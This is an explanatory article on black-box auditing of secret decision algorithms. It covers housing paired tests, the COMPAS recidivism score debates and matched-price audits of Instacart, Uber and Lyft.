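# Black-box auditing: how outsiders infer the policies of secret algorithms

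## What outsiders can see of a secret algorithm

Black-box auditing means working out what a decision-making system does from its outputs, without seeing its inner workings. Lenders, courts, shops, employers and social media companies use algorithms for scoring, pricing, ranking and advice. Many keep those algorithms secret to protect a commercial advantage or to stop people from gaming them. The people affected still see results, such as a refused loan or a list of search hits, and an outsider who collects enough of these results in the right way can often infer a good deal about the rule that produced them.

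An early example is SABRE, the computer booking system that American Airlines launched in 1960. By the mid-1970s, travel agents across the United States were using it to book flights on most airlines. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes how agents and rival airlines noticed that the first flight on the screen was often an American one, even when it was much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. Antitrust investigations followed. The company's president told Congress that it had built the system to favour its own flights, and in 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board ordered operators to disclose their sorting criteria to anyone who asked. The agents had spotted the bias without seeing any code, but they had not worked out the formula, which relied partly on seemingly neutral criteria, such as nonstop service, that favoured American's flights.

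### Policies, queries and audits

A policy is the rule that maps each situation x to an action a, or to a probability for each possible action. A person may have written the rule, or a computer may have learned it from data. A deterministic policy is a function π with π(x) = a, while a randomised policy gives a probability π(a | x). A lender that approves everyone with a credit score of 620 or more has a deterministic policy. A chatbot that answers the same question differently on two days may have a randomised policy, or it may be responding to something the user cannot see. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which.

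Someone with black-box access can see a system's outputs, and perhaps choose its inputs, but cannot see its code, training data or weights (the numbers a learned model has in place of written rules). Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare this to crash-testing a car without being able to inspect its parts. Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, contrast it with white-box access, which lets auditors inspect the model's inner workings, and with "outside-the-box" access to documentation, data and the developer's own test results. The same three levels appear in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), so these terms seem to have become standard. A query is one input together with the system's output for it, and an auditor's query budget is the number of queries that the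 auditor's resources and the operator's limits allow.

Researchers agree less on whether a black-box auditor can choose the inputs. Casper and his co-authors assume that the auditor can query the system. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026), the black-box auditor has only a pool of cases that the system has already decided. This is a large difference, because an auditor who cannot choose the inputs may never see the system in the situation that matters.

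An audit is a structured test of what a system does, run by someone other than its operator. Many writers use the word more broadly. Cen and Alur include internal auditors, whom an organisation picks from its own staff, as well as external auditors it hires and third parties such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. Third parties matter most here, and they often work without the company's cooperation or even its knowledge. The test needs structure because, as Sandvig and colleagues point out, YouTube could recommend one strange video to one person for any number of reasons. Only a systematic series of trials can reveal a pattern. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in a later work also titled *Auditing Algorithms*, define an algorithm audit as querying a system repeatedly and drawing conclusions from the results.

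Black-box auditing is now a sizeable field. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, found 62 audits of algorithms in public use. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, found 176 published by the end of 2024, excluding audits of systems that ordinary people cannot use directly, such as police facial recognition.

### From housing tests to algorithm audits

The method predates the algorithms. *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015) traces it to a civil rights committee in East Manhattan. In November 1953 and March 1954, the committee sent a Black person or couple to a broker's office to ask about a certain type of apartment, then sent a white tester to the same office with an identical request. It tested 27 firms and found discrimination at 22.

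Later studies controlled the comparison more closely. Managers assigned both testers similar incomes and households, so that both qualified for the same advertised home. In most studies they also randomised who went first, and each tester recorded the visit without talking to the other. In the spring of 1977, about 300 white and 300 Black testers shopped for housing in 40 metropolitan areas for a US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) study, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (1979). HUD's 2012 edition of the study included 8,047 paired tests.

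Two testers can get different treatment by chance, for instance because someone else took the apartment between their visits. HUD's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014) therefore distinguishes two measures. The gross measure is the share of tests in which the agent favoured the white tester. The net measure is that share minus the share in which the agent favoured the minority tester. If agents favour the white tester in 30 pairs out of 100 and the Black tester in 21, the gross measure is 30% and the net measure is 9 percentage points. The 2012 researchers put more weight on the net measure because much of the gross measure reflects chance, though the net measure can understate discrimination.

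A deeper problem is that nobody can assign race to a person at random. Two human testers always differ in other ways, and scholars disagree about how badly this biases the results. Written applications avoid this problem because researchers can write the application first and then attach a name at random. The earliest such study that Oh and Yinger found dates from 1970 and tested British employers. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, a recent American study, sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points on average, and the gap varied a lot between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. That variation matters for algorithms because someone auditing a search engine usually wants to know about that particular search engine, whereas the early housing studies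 estimated how common discrimination was across a market.

Sandvig and colleagues carried the idea over to internet platforms and described five designs:

- **Code audit.** The researcher gets hold of the code and reads it. This is less decisive than it sounds. Reddit published much of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what it did. Some of them resorted to feeding it data and looking at what came out.
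- **User survey.** The researcher asks users what the platform showed them, or asks them to share their records. Memory is unreliable, and without random assignment it is hard to say what caused any difference.
- **Scraping audit.** A script sends many requests and saves the replies. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used this approach to count 76,897 film micro-genres on Netflix.
- **Sock puppet audit.** Computer programs pose as users, so the researcher decides what kind of user the platform meets.
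- **Crowdsourced audit.** Paid or volunteer humans do the same job. In 2014 Sandvig and his co-authors thought this the most promising design, largely because US computer-misuse law seemed to forbid a program from acting like a person while allowing a person to act like a program.

Others have since revised these categories. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) lists six methods, because it separates scraping a website from using a data interface that the platform provides. Urman and colleagues drop the distinction between scraping and sock puppets. They argue that researchers now automate browsers for many purposes, so it is more informative to ask whether a study imitates a particular kind of user.

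### How much the auditor controls

These schemes mostly describe how the data reaches the researcher. To infer a policy, it seems more useful to ask how much the auditor controls the inputs.

An outsider who can only watch an algorithm sees its actions as they happen, but other people or events determine the situations it responds to. The outsider also may not see everything the algorithm took into account. A trader who studies the orders of a rival's automated system is in roughly this position.

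Past records don't let auditors choose the inputs either, but they do pair each decision with at least some of the facts behind it. Journalists used such records to investigate COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. New York City's rules for auditing automated hiring tools also favour past records. Cen and Alur explain that auditors may use test data only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result. But the recorded facts tend to be correlated. If nearly all applicants from poor districts also have low credit scores, a lender's records may not reveal which of the two it counts against them. A feature of a policy is identifiable if enough data of the available kind could determine it. If two explanations predict the same decision in every case that occurs, more cases will not distinguish them.

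Matched comparisons between people remove some of these links, because the auditor picks people who differ in one respect and has them approach the system in the same way. These people still bring their own histories, however. Simulated users, or sock puppets, have only the history the auditor gives them, but they only approximate real people.

An auditor has the most control when free to choose the queries. The auditor can invent applicants, base each query on earlier answers, and submit the same application twice with a single field changed. If the policy is deterministic and nothing else has changed, a different answer proves that the field mattered for that application, which a pair of human testers could never fully establish. Cen and Alur describe the results of black-box AI audits as "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. This seems too strong, because it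 assumes that the operator treats the auditor's queries like everyone else's.

An auditor who can choose the queries still needs to know the population. Chosen queries reveal what a policy would do in a given situation, but not how often that situation arises. For fairness, Ajarra and Basu (2026) state explicitly in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* that the gap between two groups depends on both the model and who the applicants are.

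### Three questions about one lender

Take a lender that looks at two facts, a credit score from 300 to 850 and a postcode, of which there are 40,000. It approves every applicant who scores at least 620 and refuses everyone else, except in one postcode, where it always refuses. The same application always gets the same answer. An auditor who cannot see the rule might ask:

1. What share of applicants does the lender approve, and how far does that share differ between two groups?
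2. What is the lender's rule?
3. Is there any place where the lender departs from its usual rule, and if so, where?

The first question calls for property estimation, which means measuring one fact about a policy. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) gives a standard way to state the goal. Using at most T queries, the auditor wants an estimate μ̂ that falls within a chosen margin ε of the true value μ, with at most a small chance δ of missing. In symbols, P(|μ̂ − μ| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

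The second calls for reconstruction, which means recovering the policy or a copy that behaves the same way. Ajarra and Basu describe the usual procedure. The auditor starts with a set of candidate rules, picks an input on which they disagree, observes the system's output, and discards every candidate that predicted a different result. This works only if the true rule is among the candidates. An auditor who considers only cut-offs and never asks about the odd postcode will be completely confident that the rule is a cut-off of 620.

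That postcode is a hidden exception, a rare situation in which a policy departs from its usual pattern. The third aim is to look for such exceptions, which requires a very different number of queries from the other two.

In *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?*, Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025) similarly sort platform audits by purpose. They distinguish studies that measure a known risk, reverse-engineer a system or uncover previously unknown risks, and they add a category for interface design. Studies that uncover unknown risks typically begin when a user notices something odd. The researchers say each kind of study can help prepare for another. That is a sensible way to plan research, but completing one kind of study does not achieve the purposes of the others.

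An auditor can accurately estimate a statistic about an algorithm's decisions without learning the rule behind them. For example, a lender that drew lots could have the same approval rate as one that used credit scores. Ajarra and Basu found in experiments that an auditor could estimate fairness accurately while several different models still fitted all the algorithm's answers. They count this as an advantage, since a company can then submit to an audit without revealing its model.

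An auditor who reconstructed the algorithm exactly could answer all three questions, provided they also knew who applies. But auditors usually end up with an approximate copy. The standard reconstruction procedure ignores group membership, as Ajarra and Basu note, so the copy may be less accurate for some groups than for others, which could distort a fairness estimate based on it.

An auditor could have an accurate estimate of the approval rate and a nearly perfect copy of the rule, yet miss the exception and be wrong about every creditworthy person in that postcode. If scores are whole numbers, the 551 possible scores and 40,000 postcodes make 22,040,000 possible applications. The plain rule "approve at 620 or above" is wrong only for the 231 scores from 620 to 850 in the one postcode, or about one application in 95,000. If applicants are spread evenly across postcodes, the exception shifts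 the overall approval rate by at most 0.0025 percentage points, far too little for an ordinary estimate to detect.

It does not work in the other direction either. Someone who lives there, has a score of 800 and gets refused has met the exception on the first try, but does not learn the cut-off or the approval rate and may not even realise that the postcode was the reason. Further queries could establish these things, but not whether the lender meant to exclude the area, was reacting to a wave of fraud or had made a mistake in its software, because, as Cen and Alur stress, black-box evidence cannot reveal the developers' intentions.

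## Inferring a formula from past decisions: the COMPAS recidivism score

Journalists and academics have tried to work out from past records how COMPAS, the reoffending score, rates defendants. The software, made by Northpointe (now called equivant), collects 137 items about each person from an interview and criminal records. It produces scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of any new offence and another for the risk of a violent one. Just before the news organisation ProPublica published its 2016 investigation, *Machine Bias*, Northpointe told the reporters the basics of its formula, including that it considers education and employment, but did not share the calculations.

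### ProPublica's study

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters chose Broward County, Florida, because it is large, uses COMPAS before trial and is in a state with strong open-records laws. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed there in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, and kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial. They then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases.

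They counted people as reoffending if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, the period given in Northpointe's guide for practitioners. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date did not count. Arrest is an imperfect measure of crime because, as *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) points out, nobody observes reoffending directly. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, the error rates will also be inaccurate.

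COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica grouped medium and high together as "higher risk" and compared the labels with what happened to 7,214 people. The figures for Black and white defendants were:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
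| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Share with a new arrest (base rate) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Share of those without a new arrest who had a higher score (false positive rate) | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Share of those with a new arrest who had a low score (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of those with a higher score who had a new arrest (predictive value) | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a higher score, while white defendants who reoffended were much more likely than black ones to have a low score.

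These rates describe how well the score predicts, but not what goes into it. To get closer to the formula, ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to 6,172 defendants. This is an equation for the probability p that a person gets a higher score:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −1.526 + 0.477 × Black + 1.308 × (under 25) − 1.356 × (over 45) + 0.269 × (number of priors) + …

The remaining terms cover sex, other racial groups, the seriousness of the charge and whether police arrested the person again within two years. ProPublica concluded that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score after adjusting for all these factors.

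The relative difference between Black and white defendants depends on their other characteristics. It is 45% for a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and does not reoffend. Under the equation, his chance of a higher score is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is Black. With ten priors, the chances are 76% and 84%, a relative difference of only 10%.

### Why both sides could be right about the errors

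Northpointe replied that the score was fair by a different measure. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the reply, similar proportions of each group reoffended among those whom COMPAS labelled high-risk. ProPublica's own table supports this, with proportions of 63.0% and 59.1%.

The two claims are compatible because the groups had different base rates. Take two invented groups of 100 people, and a score that is equally good at finding reoffenders in both and whose warnings are equally reliable in both:

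| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 50 | 40 |
| Reoffenders with a higher score | 30 | 24 |
| Non-reoffenders with a higher score | 20 | 16 |
| Predictive value | 30 of 50 = 60% | 24 of 40 = 60% |
| False negative rate | 20 of 50 = 40% | 16 of 40 = 40% |
| False positive rate | 20 of 50 = 40% | 16 of 60 = 27% |

Group A has more reoffenders, so the score flags more of its people. At equal reliability that means more mistaken flags, and group A also has fewer non-reoffenders to share them. In general, if p is the base rate, v the predictive value and m the false negative rate, then

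false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

If two groups have the same predictive value v and miss rate m but different reoffending rates p, their false positive rates must differ, unless the score produces no false alarms or never flags a reoffender. In Broward County, the false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. This ratio is the product of 1.63 from the first factor in the formula, 1.38 from the last, and 0.85 from the slightly higher predictive value for Black defendants.

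Northpointe also objected that ProPublica should not have combined medium and high scores. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that counting only high scores widens the gap, with false positive rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. Its answer on base rates is weaker. It cites likelihood ratios, which measure how much a higher score should raise one's estimate of the risk. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, and ProPublica infers that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Its own table shows the opposite, because Black defendants had a higher base rate.

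The criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp concluded in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias. That conclusion depends partly on which measure of fairness one prefers, which data about the score can't settle.

ProPublica's data also contained a mistake. Its criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so it had less than two years of follow-up for anyone scored after 1 April 2014. It kept these people if they had reoffended and dropped them if they had not. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that this raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The false positive and false negative rates barely changed, so ProPublica's main comparison still holds. However, if those error rates are held fixed, correcting the base rate lowers the overall predictive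 value from 61% to about 52%.

### Reading the effect of age from the edge of the data

Rather than ask how accurate the score was, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to recover part of the formula. Northpointe's guide gives the violent score as a weighted sum:

violent score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

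The guide does not give the weights. It also does not explain how the last three inputs, which are subscales, each combine several questionnaire items. The general score has the same form, with subscales for criminal involvement, substance abuse, and vocation and education. The sum is a raw score, which the software converts to a number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a local population. Rudin and colleagues worked with the raw scores.

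The public data included only 15 of the 40 questionnaire items behind the two scores: all four on criminal involvement, eight of the nine on violence and three of the five on noncompliance. It included none of the 12 items on vocation and education or the 10 on substance abuse.

The gaps in the data make an ordinary regression unreliable. If younger defendants also tend to give answers about drugs that indicate higher risk, a regression that omits those answers will attribute some of the answers' effect to age. Rudin and colleagues raise this objection to ProPublica's analysis and to two other attempts to explain the score, one by Tan and colleagues and one by Stevenson and Slobogin.

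They got round this by looking only at the lowest scores. They assumed that the formula adds up a separate term for each input, and that every input except the two ages can only raise the score. They also assumed that at most ages, at least one person in the data had the lowest possible value on every subscale and was facing a first arrest. That person should have the lowest score for their age, and only age should contribute to it. Other people's answers, recorded or not, push their scores above that minimum. The lower edge of a plot of raw score against age therefore traces the effect of age, even though most of the other inputs are missing.

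That edge was a curve, although it would be a straight line if the guide's formula were literally correct. The researchers first fitted smooth curves to the edge and discarded the people who fell more than 0.05 below it, fewer than ten per score, presumably because their ages were wrong. They then fitted connected straight lines to the lowest scores among people with no known criminal history who were facing a first arrest, using 100 such people for the general score and 92 for the violent score.

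| Score | Age range | Fitted age term |
|---|---|---|
| General | up to 33.27 | −0.056 × age − 0.181 |
| General | 33.27 to 49.82 | −0.033 × age − 0.961 |
| General | 49.82 and over | −0.021 × age − 1.534 |
| Violent | up to 21.77 | −0.205 × age + 1.815 |
| Violent | 21.77 to 34.51 | −0.070 × age − 1.114 |
| Violent | 34.51 to 47.91 | −0.040 × age − 2.151 |
| Violent | 47.91 and over | −0.026 × age − 2.865 |

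Each additional year of age therefore lowers the violent score about eight times as much at 20 as at 50. For scale, *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) reports that COMPAS raw scores in the Broward data range from roughly −3 to 3.

This is a clever way to extract one term from a formula when most of its inputs are missing, but the edge alone cannot separate the effect of current age from that of age at first arrest. People at the edge were facing a first arrest, so their two ages were the same, and the curve shows the two age terms combined.

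The more serious problem is the assumption that, at nearly every age, someone has the lowest value on every other input. Rudin and colleagues could check this fully for criminal involvement and partly for violence and noncompliance, but not at all for vocation and education or for substance abuse. The assumption seems weakest for the youngest defendants. If hardly any 19-year-old has the kind of job history that earns the lowest vocational value, the edge will be too high at that age, and some of what looks like a steep effect of age will be an effect of employment. The researchers call the curve a conjecture and accept that only the company could confirm it.

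### What this means for the race finding

ProPublica's regression grouped people into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45) and ignored age differences within each band. But on the fitted curves, the general score falls by 0.87 between ages 25 and 45, and the violent score falls by 0.92 between 18 and 24. Black defendants in the data were also younger than white defendants, with a median age of 27 against 33. If they were younger within each band too, the regression would attribute some of the effect of their age to their race.

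Rudin and colleagues repeated ProPublica's regression and also got a large race coefficient. They then subtracted the fitted age curve from each score and tested whether adding race to a model that already used the available criminal history helped predict the remainder. After trying four kinds of model on each of the two scores, they concluded that race did not improve the predictions and that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

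Their numbers support "at most weak" but not quite "no improvement". Adding race reduced the typical prediction error in all eight comparisons, by about 2% to 3%. In one model of the general score, the error fell from 0.521 to 0.506. Finding a fault in ProPublica's regression removes one piece of evidence that race matters, but it doesn't prove that COMPAS ignores race.

They also showed that one can infer little about a score's inputs from the gap in its error rates. They tested a rule that predicts a new arrest for anyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, although the rule uses neither race nor criminal record. The gap for COMPAS was about twice as large, so age alone does not reproduce it. But Rudin and colleagues cite earlier work in which a simple model using age and the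 number of prior offences was as unequal as COMPAS.

More surprisingly, after subtracting the age curves, the researchers could predict little of what remained of the scores from people's criminal histories. One man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, had the lowest possible score for violent recidivism. The researchers assumed that missing questionnaire answers could only raise a score, so those answers could explain a score that looked too high but not one that looked too low. They therefore suspected that someone had entered wrong data or left some out. The error could instead be in the public data. The researchers relied heavily on ProPublica's database, and at an error rate of 3.75%, many of its 11,757 people would have had a wrong criminal history.

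### Northpointe's reply in 2020

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza of Northpointe wrote a commentary on the reconstruction. Rudin and colleagues quoted parts of it and responded in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). The company said the researchers had mistaken a "clearly informal description" for a full technical account, and that the guide was not the place to discuss how the model transforms its variables. Rudin and colleagues replied that the description was an equation. They also took the company's response as a sign that COMPAS transforms age nonlinearly, as they had inferred. That seems right, though the company did not confirm the shape of their curve or its coefficients.

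A second objection concerned a check on that curve. After subtracting it, the researchers had found that adding age to their models hardly improved the predictions, and took this as evidence that they had captured the whole effect of age. Northpointe pointed out that the models without age still included age at first arrest, which tends to rise with current age, so they already contained much of the information the test was supposed to withhold. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none. This doesn't fully answer the objection that the comparison couldn't show whether they had captured the whole effect of age.

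Northpointe also said that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges, and one arrest can produce several charges. When the researchers grouped charges from the same day into one arrest and plotted the general score again, a clearer lower edge appeared for criminal history. They thought they might be able to recover that term too with cleaner records. Their earlier finding that criminal history mattered little was therefore at least partly due to measuring it wrongly.

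The company had already disputed the claim that COMPAS uses 137 inputs, which two researchers, Dressel and Farid, made in 2018. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that nearly all of these assess a person's needs, such as treatment, and that the risk score has "six inputs only". Rudin and colleagues later accepted that the violent score depends on at most 26 of the 137 items. The counts of six and 26 may be compatible if equivant counts each subscale as one input. Even with the smaller number, the outside analyses were missing inputs, because the public data lacked 15 of those 26 items.

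### What the records could not identify

Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the company was trying to make its model public under a patent. The company does not seem to have released the full formula since. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) still calls the algorithm proprietary and prints the guide's weighted sum without values for the weights.

Researchers still test the score, but mostly for other things. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a 2026 study from New Mexico, examines how accurately it predicts. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) is closer to the question about race. Partial identification means finding the range of answers that fit the data when the data cannot narrow them to one. The study uses this method on ProPublica's data to try to separate a direct effect of race on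 the score from effects that run through other variables. But besides race, sex and age, it uses only prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, so it also lacks the questionnaire answers.

More records of the same kind would not fill this gap. Imagine that COMPAS asks how hard it is to find work, on a scale from 1 to 10, and that outsiders never see the answers. Two different formulas could then produce the same public data:

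- **Same standard, different answers.** The formula adds half a point for anyone who answers 7 or more. Among people of the same age and criminal record, 60% of Black defendants and 40% of white defendants do so.
- **Different standards, same answers.** Both groups answer alike, with a tenth of each group at every number. The formula adds half a point for Black defendants who answer 5 or more, but only for white defendants who answer 7 or more.

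Under either formula, 60% of Black defendants and 40% of white defendants get the extra half point. Even with ten million records of age, race, criminal history and score, an auditor would see the same pattern and find the same race effect in a regression. Yet the first formula does not use race, while the second scores people with identical answers differently. The auditor therefore cannot identify a direct effect of race from these records.

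The age curve avoided this problem only because Rudin and colleagues could argue that the missing inputs were at their lowest for the people at the edge. They had no comparable argument for race, since their edge method gives no information about defendants whose unseen answers raised their scores. Someone with the completed questionnaires could compare Black and white defendants who gave the same answers. Someone able to run the software could tell the two formulas apart with two queries, entering an answer of 5 each time and changing only the defendant's race.

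## Comparing the prices shown to different customers

Prices are easier to audit than risk scores because anyone can ask for one. In a matched comparison, several customers ask for the price of the same product, in the same place, at the same time, and the auditor looks for differences. The price is some function of five things:

price = f(product, place, time, customer, chance)

If two people get different prices for the same product at the same place and time, then either something the seller knows about them or a random draw by the seller's software must affect the price. An auditor can't tell which from the comparison alone. The inference also requires that the product, place and time really match, which is fairly simple to arrange for a box of cereal and much harder for a taxi ride.

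### Groceries on Instacart

In September 2025, the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, with the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports and the non-profit newsroom More Perfect Union, ran five tests of the grocery delivery platform Instacart, at two Target and three Safeway stores. In four of them, shoppers joined a video call, entered the same store address, put the same 18 to 20 items in their baskets and sent in screenshots. In the fifth, the shoppers sat together in a conference room about a mile from the store, so that their location was also the same. The results of that test looked no different from those of the other four.

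Of the 437 people who took part, 193 sent in usable data. Other submissions had missing items, the wrong store or the wrong size of box. Losing more than half the sample weakens the main finding only slightly, because two correct screenshots with different prices are enough to show a difference. But it makes the estimated share of shoppers shown each price less certain.

Instacart offered 74% of the items at more than one price. At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the customer. Where prices varied, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and as much as 23% above it. Basket totals varied by about 7%.

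Shoppers fell into a few groups whose members saw identical prices for every item. At a Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota, seven groups covered nearly everyone. About a quarter of shoppers saw the lowest total, $81.24, and 5% saw the highest, $86.78. The researchers checked whether age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart could explain the differences, first one at a time and then together in regressions. They found no meaningful link, but with 193 people across five stores, they could have detected only a fairly large effect. They also did not collect shopping history in the Safeway tests, so the finding about past Instacart use comes from the two Target stores alone.

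Instacart told the researchers that it assigned customers to price tests at random, by product category and location, and used no personal or demographic data. The prices fit this account reasonably well. One shopper with the lowest total still saw the highest prices for peanut butter and carrots, which would be odd if the software had marked that person for lower prices. Instacart, which acquired the software when it bought Eversight in 2022, had also advertised it as a way to run price experiments that shoppers would not notice.

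The groups suggest that Instacart made one draw that settled most of a shopper's prices at a given store, rather than a separate draw for each category. With separate draws, five categories with three equally likely price levels each would give 3⁵ = 243 possible baskets, and most of the 45 or so shoppers in a typical online test would have had a basket that no one else had.

How much the tests cost people also depends on whether Instacart drew their prices at random for each order. The researchers estimated that the 7% variation could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, which is the difference between always getting the highest total and always getting the lowest. With a new draw for each order, a household would pay close to the average over time. Participants signed up for a single session, so the researchers could not tell from the data whether people stayed in their groups.

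The researchers published their findings on 9 December 2025. On 22 December, Instacart announced that it was ending all item price tests immediately, and repeated that it had never based them on personal data or shopping behaviour. Retailers had been able to use the tests since 2023, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025), and Instacart would not say how many customers had been affected. It promised that two families buying the same items from the same store at the same time would now see the same prices. That promise is unusually easy to audit, since one well-matched pair of shoppers could refute it. However, it does not cover everything that affects the bill, because Instacart still lets retailers and brands test promotions and discounts, as Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*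 reports.

### Rides with Uber and Lyft

In March and April 2026, Consumer Reports tried the same approach on Uber and Lyft, the two largest American ride-hailing companies. Its *Different Prices for the Same Ride* reports that 174 volunteers checked prices without booking on 30 routes in 17 states, 15 on Uber and 15 on Lyft. The lead reporter, Derek Kravitz, says in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on Uber, Lyft, and Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) that 33 to 65 people took part in each of the three virtual tests. Volunteers also bought rides in Portland, Oregon, where ten people got eight different prices for the same airport trip.

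Each of the 30 routes had at least two clusters of prices that were 5% or more apart. Across the routes, the median gap between the lowest and highest price groups was 42.4%. For an 18-mile Lyft trip across the Kansas City area, 55 people got 29 different prices. About half got quotes of roughly $40, but seven got quotes below $31, and the highest fare was more than double the lowest.

Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) objected that prices were similar, with over 80% of original fares (before discounts) within 5% of the median in the partial data Uber had received. Both figures could be right, because Uber counted the fares near the median, while Consumer Reports compared the highest and lowest prices and seems to have used what riders would have paid after discounts.

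The price gap between customers can look much larger when auditors compare final prices instead of starting fares. In the Phoenix area, 18 volunteers recorded an Uber fare at 5:47 p.m. Their starting fares ran from about $55 to $60, a gap of roughly 9%. Thirteen of them got promotions, such as 5% or $8.24 off, and the final prices ran from $41.21 to $56.96, a gap of 38%. In Atlanta, 37 volunteers priced a five-mile Lyft ride at 8:26 p.m. They saw starting fares of either about $12.93 or $14.99, but after discounts the cheapest ride cost $2.28.

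Discounts caused most of the price spread on these two routes, and both companies acknowledge using personal data to decide who gets discounts. Uber told CBS News that it "does not personalize prices, period", which can only be true of the fare before discounts.

Uber also said that the gap between the highest and lowest prices is very sensitive to outliers and mistakes, and it soon gave an example. On 25 June, it wrote that it had identified the volunteers from the anonymised data and found three user errors. One person had set the app to Uber Reserve, which is for trips booked ahead and usually costs more. After Consumer Reports removed that person's five prices, the median gap fell from the originally published 49.8% to 42.4%. The corrections also raised the share of discounts that Consumer Reports judged fake from 10.8% to 12.4%.

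### When is a discount fake?

Uber says that Consumer Reports took the median undiscounted fare on each route as the true price, and called a discount fake if the rider would still have paid more than that. In Uber's example, the median fare on a route is $10, and a rider whose own fare was $12 gets $1 off and pays $11. The method would count this as a fake discount even though the rider saved a dollar.

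This is a fair point, so the 12.4% could include some real discounts on expensive requests. But it doesn't explain why so many discounted fares matched the undiscounted price almost exactly. On a short trip in Miami, one volunteer saw a fare of $14.95 with no promotion. Of the 24 people on that route who saw a discount, 19 would have paid within a dollar of that, although most of the crossed-out fares were around $22.13. If real discounts had applied to fares that differed for other reasons, the discounted fares should have varied more. Keith Chen, who used to lead economic research at Uber, also thought the data showed a baseline price.

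Uber has a better answer for some of these cases. One volunteer in Florida saw $82.08 crossed out and a fare of $65.95, while 40 others saw fares between $65.93 and $65.99. The volunteer's screen also showed the message "Fares lower than usual". Uber says that the crossed-out figure beside this message is a comparison with past fares and does not indicate a discount. That would explain why the volunteer's fare matched the others. If so, the disagreement is about what riders think a crossed-out price means, and a survey of riders could help resolve it better than more price data.

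### Timing and the observer effect

More broadly, the companies object that no two requests are for the same ride. Uber says its prices can change within seconds as drivers, riders and traffic move. GPS errors can also give two phones side by side different pick-up points. Most of the volunteers' quotes on a route were within six minutes of each other, and many were in the same minute, but a screenshot records the time only to the minute. Uber also holds a quoted fare for a while, so a rider may screenshot a price that the app calculated earlier.

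Len Sherman of Columbia Business School told Consumer Reports that its test had controlled for time and for supply and demand. This overstates the test's controls, since the article itself lists driver supply, traffic, routing and the precision of riders' locations among the factors the analysis did not control for.

A better reply is that several volunteers got the same price on nearly every route, which would be surprising if tiny differences in timing and location gave every request its own price. However, clusters can also appear when a price changes once during the test. The two starting fares in Atlanta could have come from a single update partway through 8:26. That would explain them if every $12.93 quote came before every $14.99 quote, but not if the two were mixed together. The volunteers' screenshots are too coarse to distinguish these cases, but a log of requests easily could.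 Uber presumably has such a log for its own routes, since Kravitz told The Capitol Forum that the company had re-identified all 174 volunteers.

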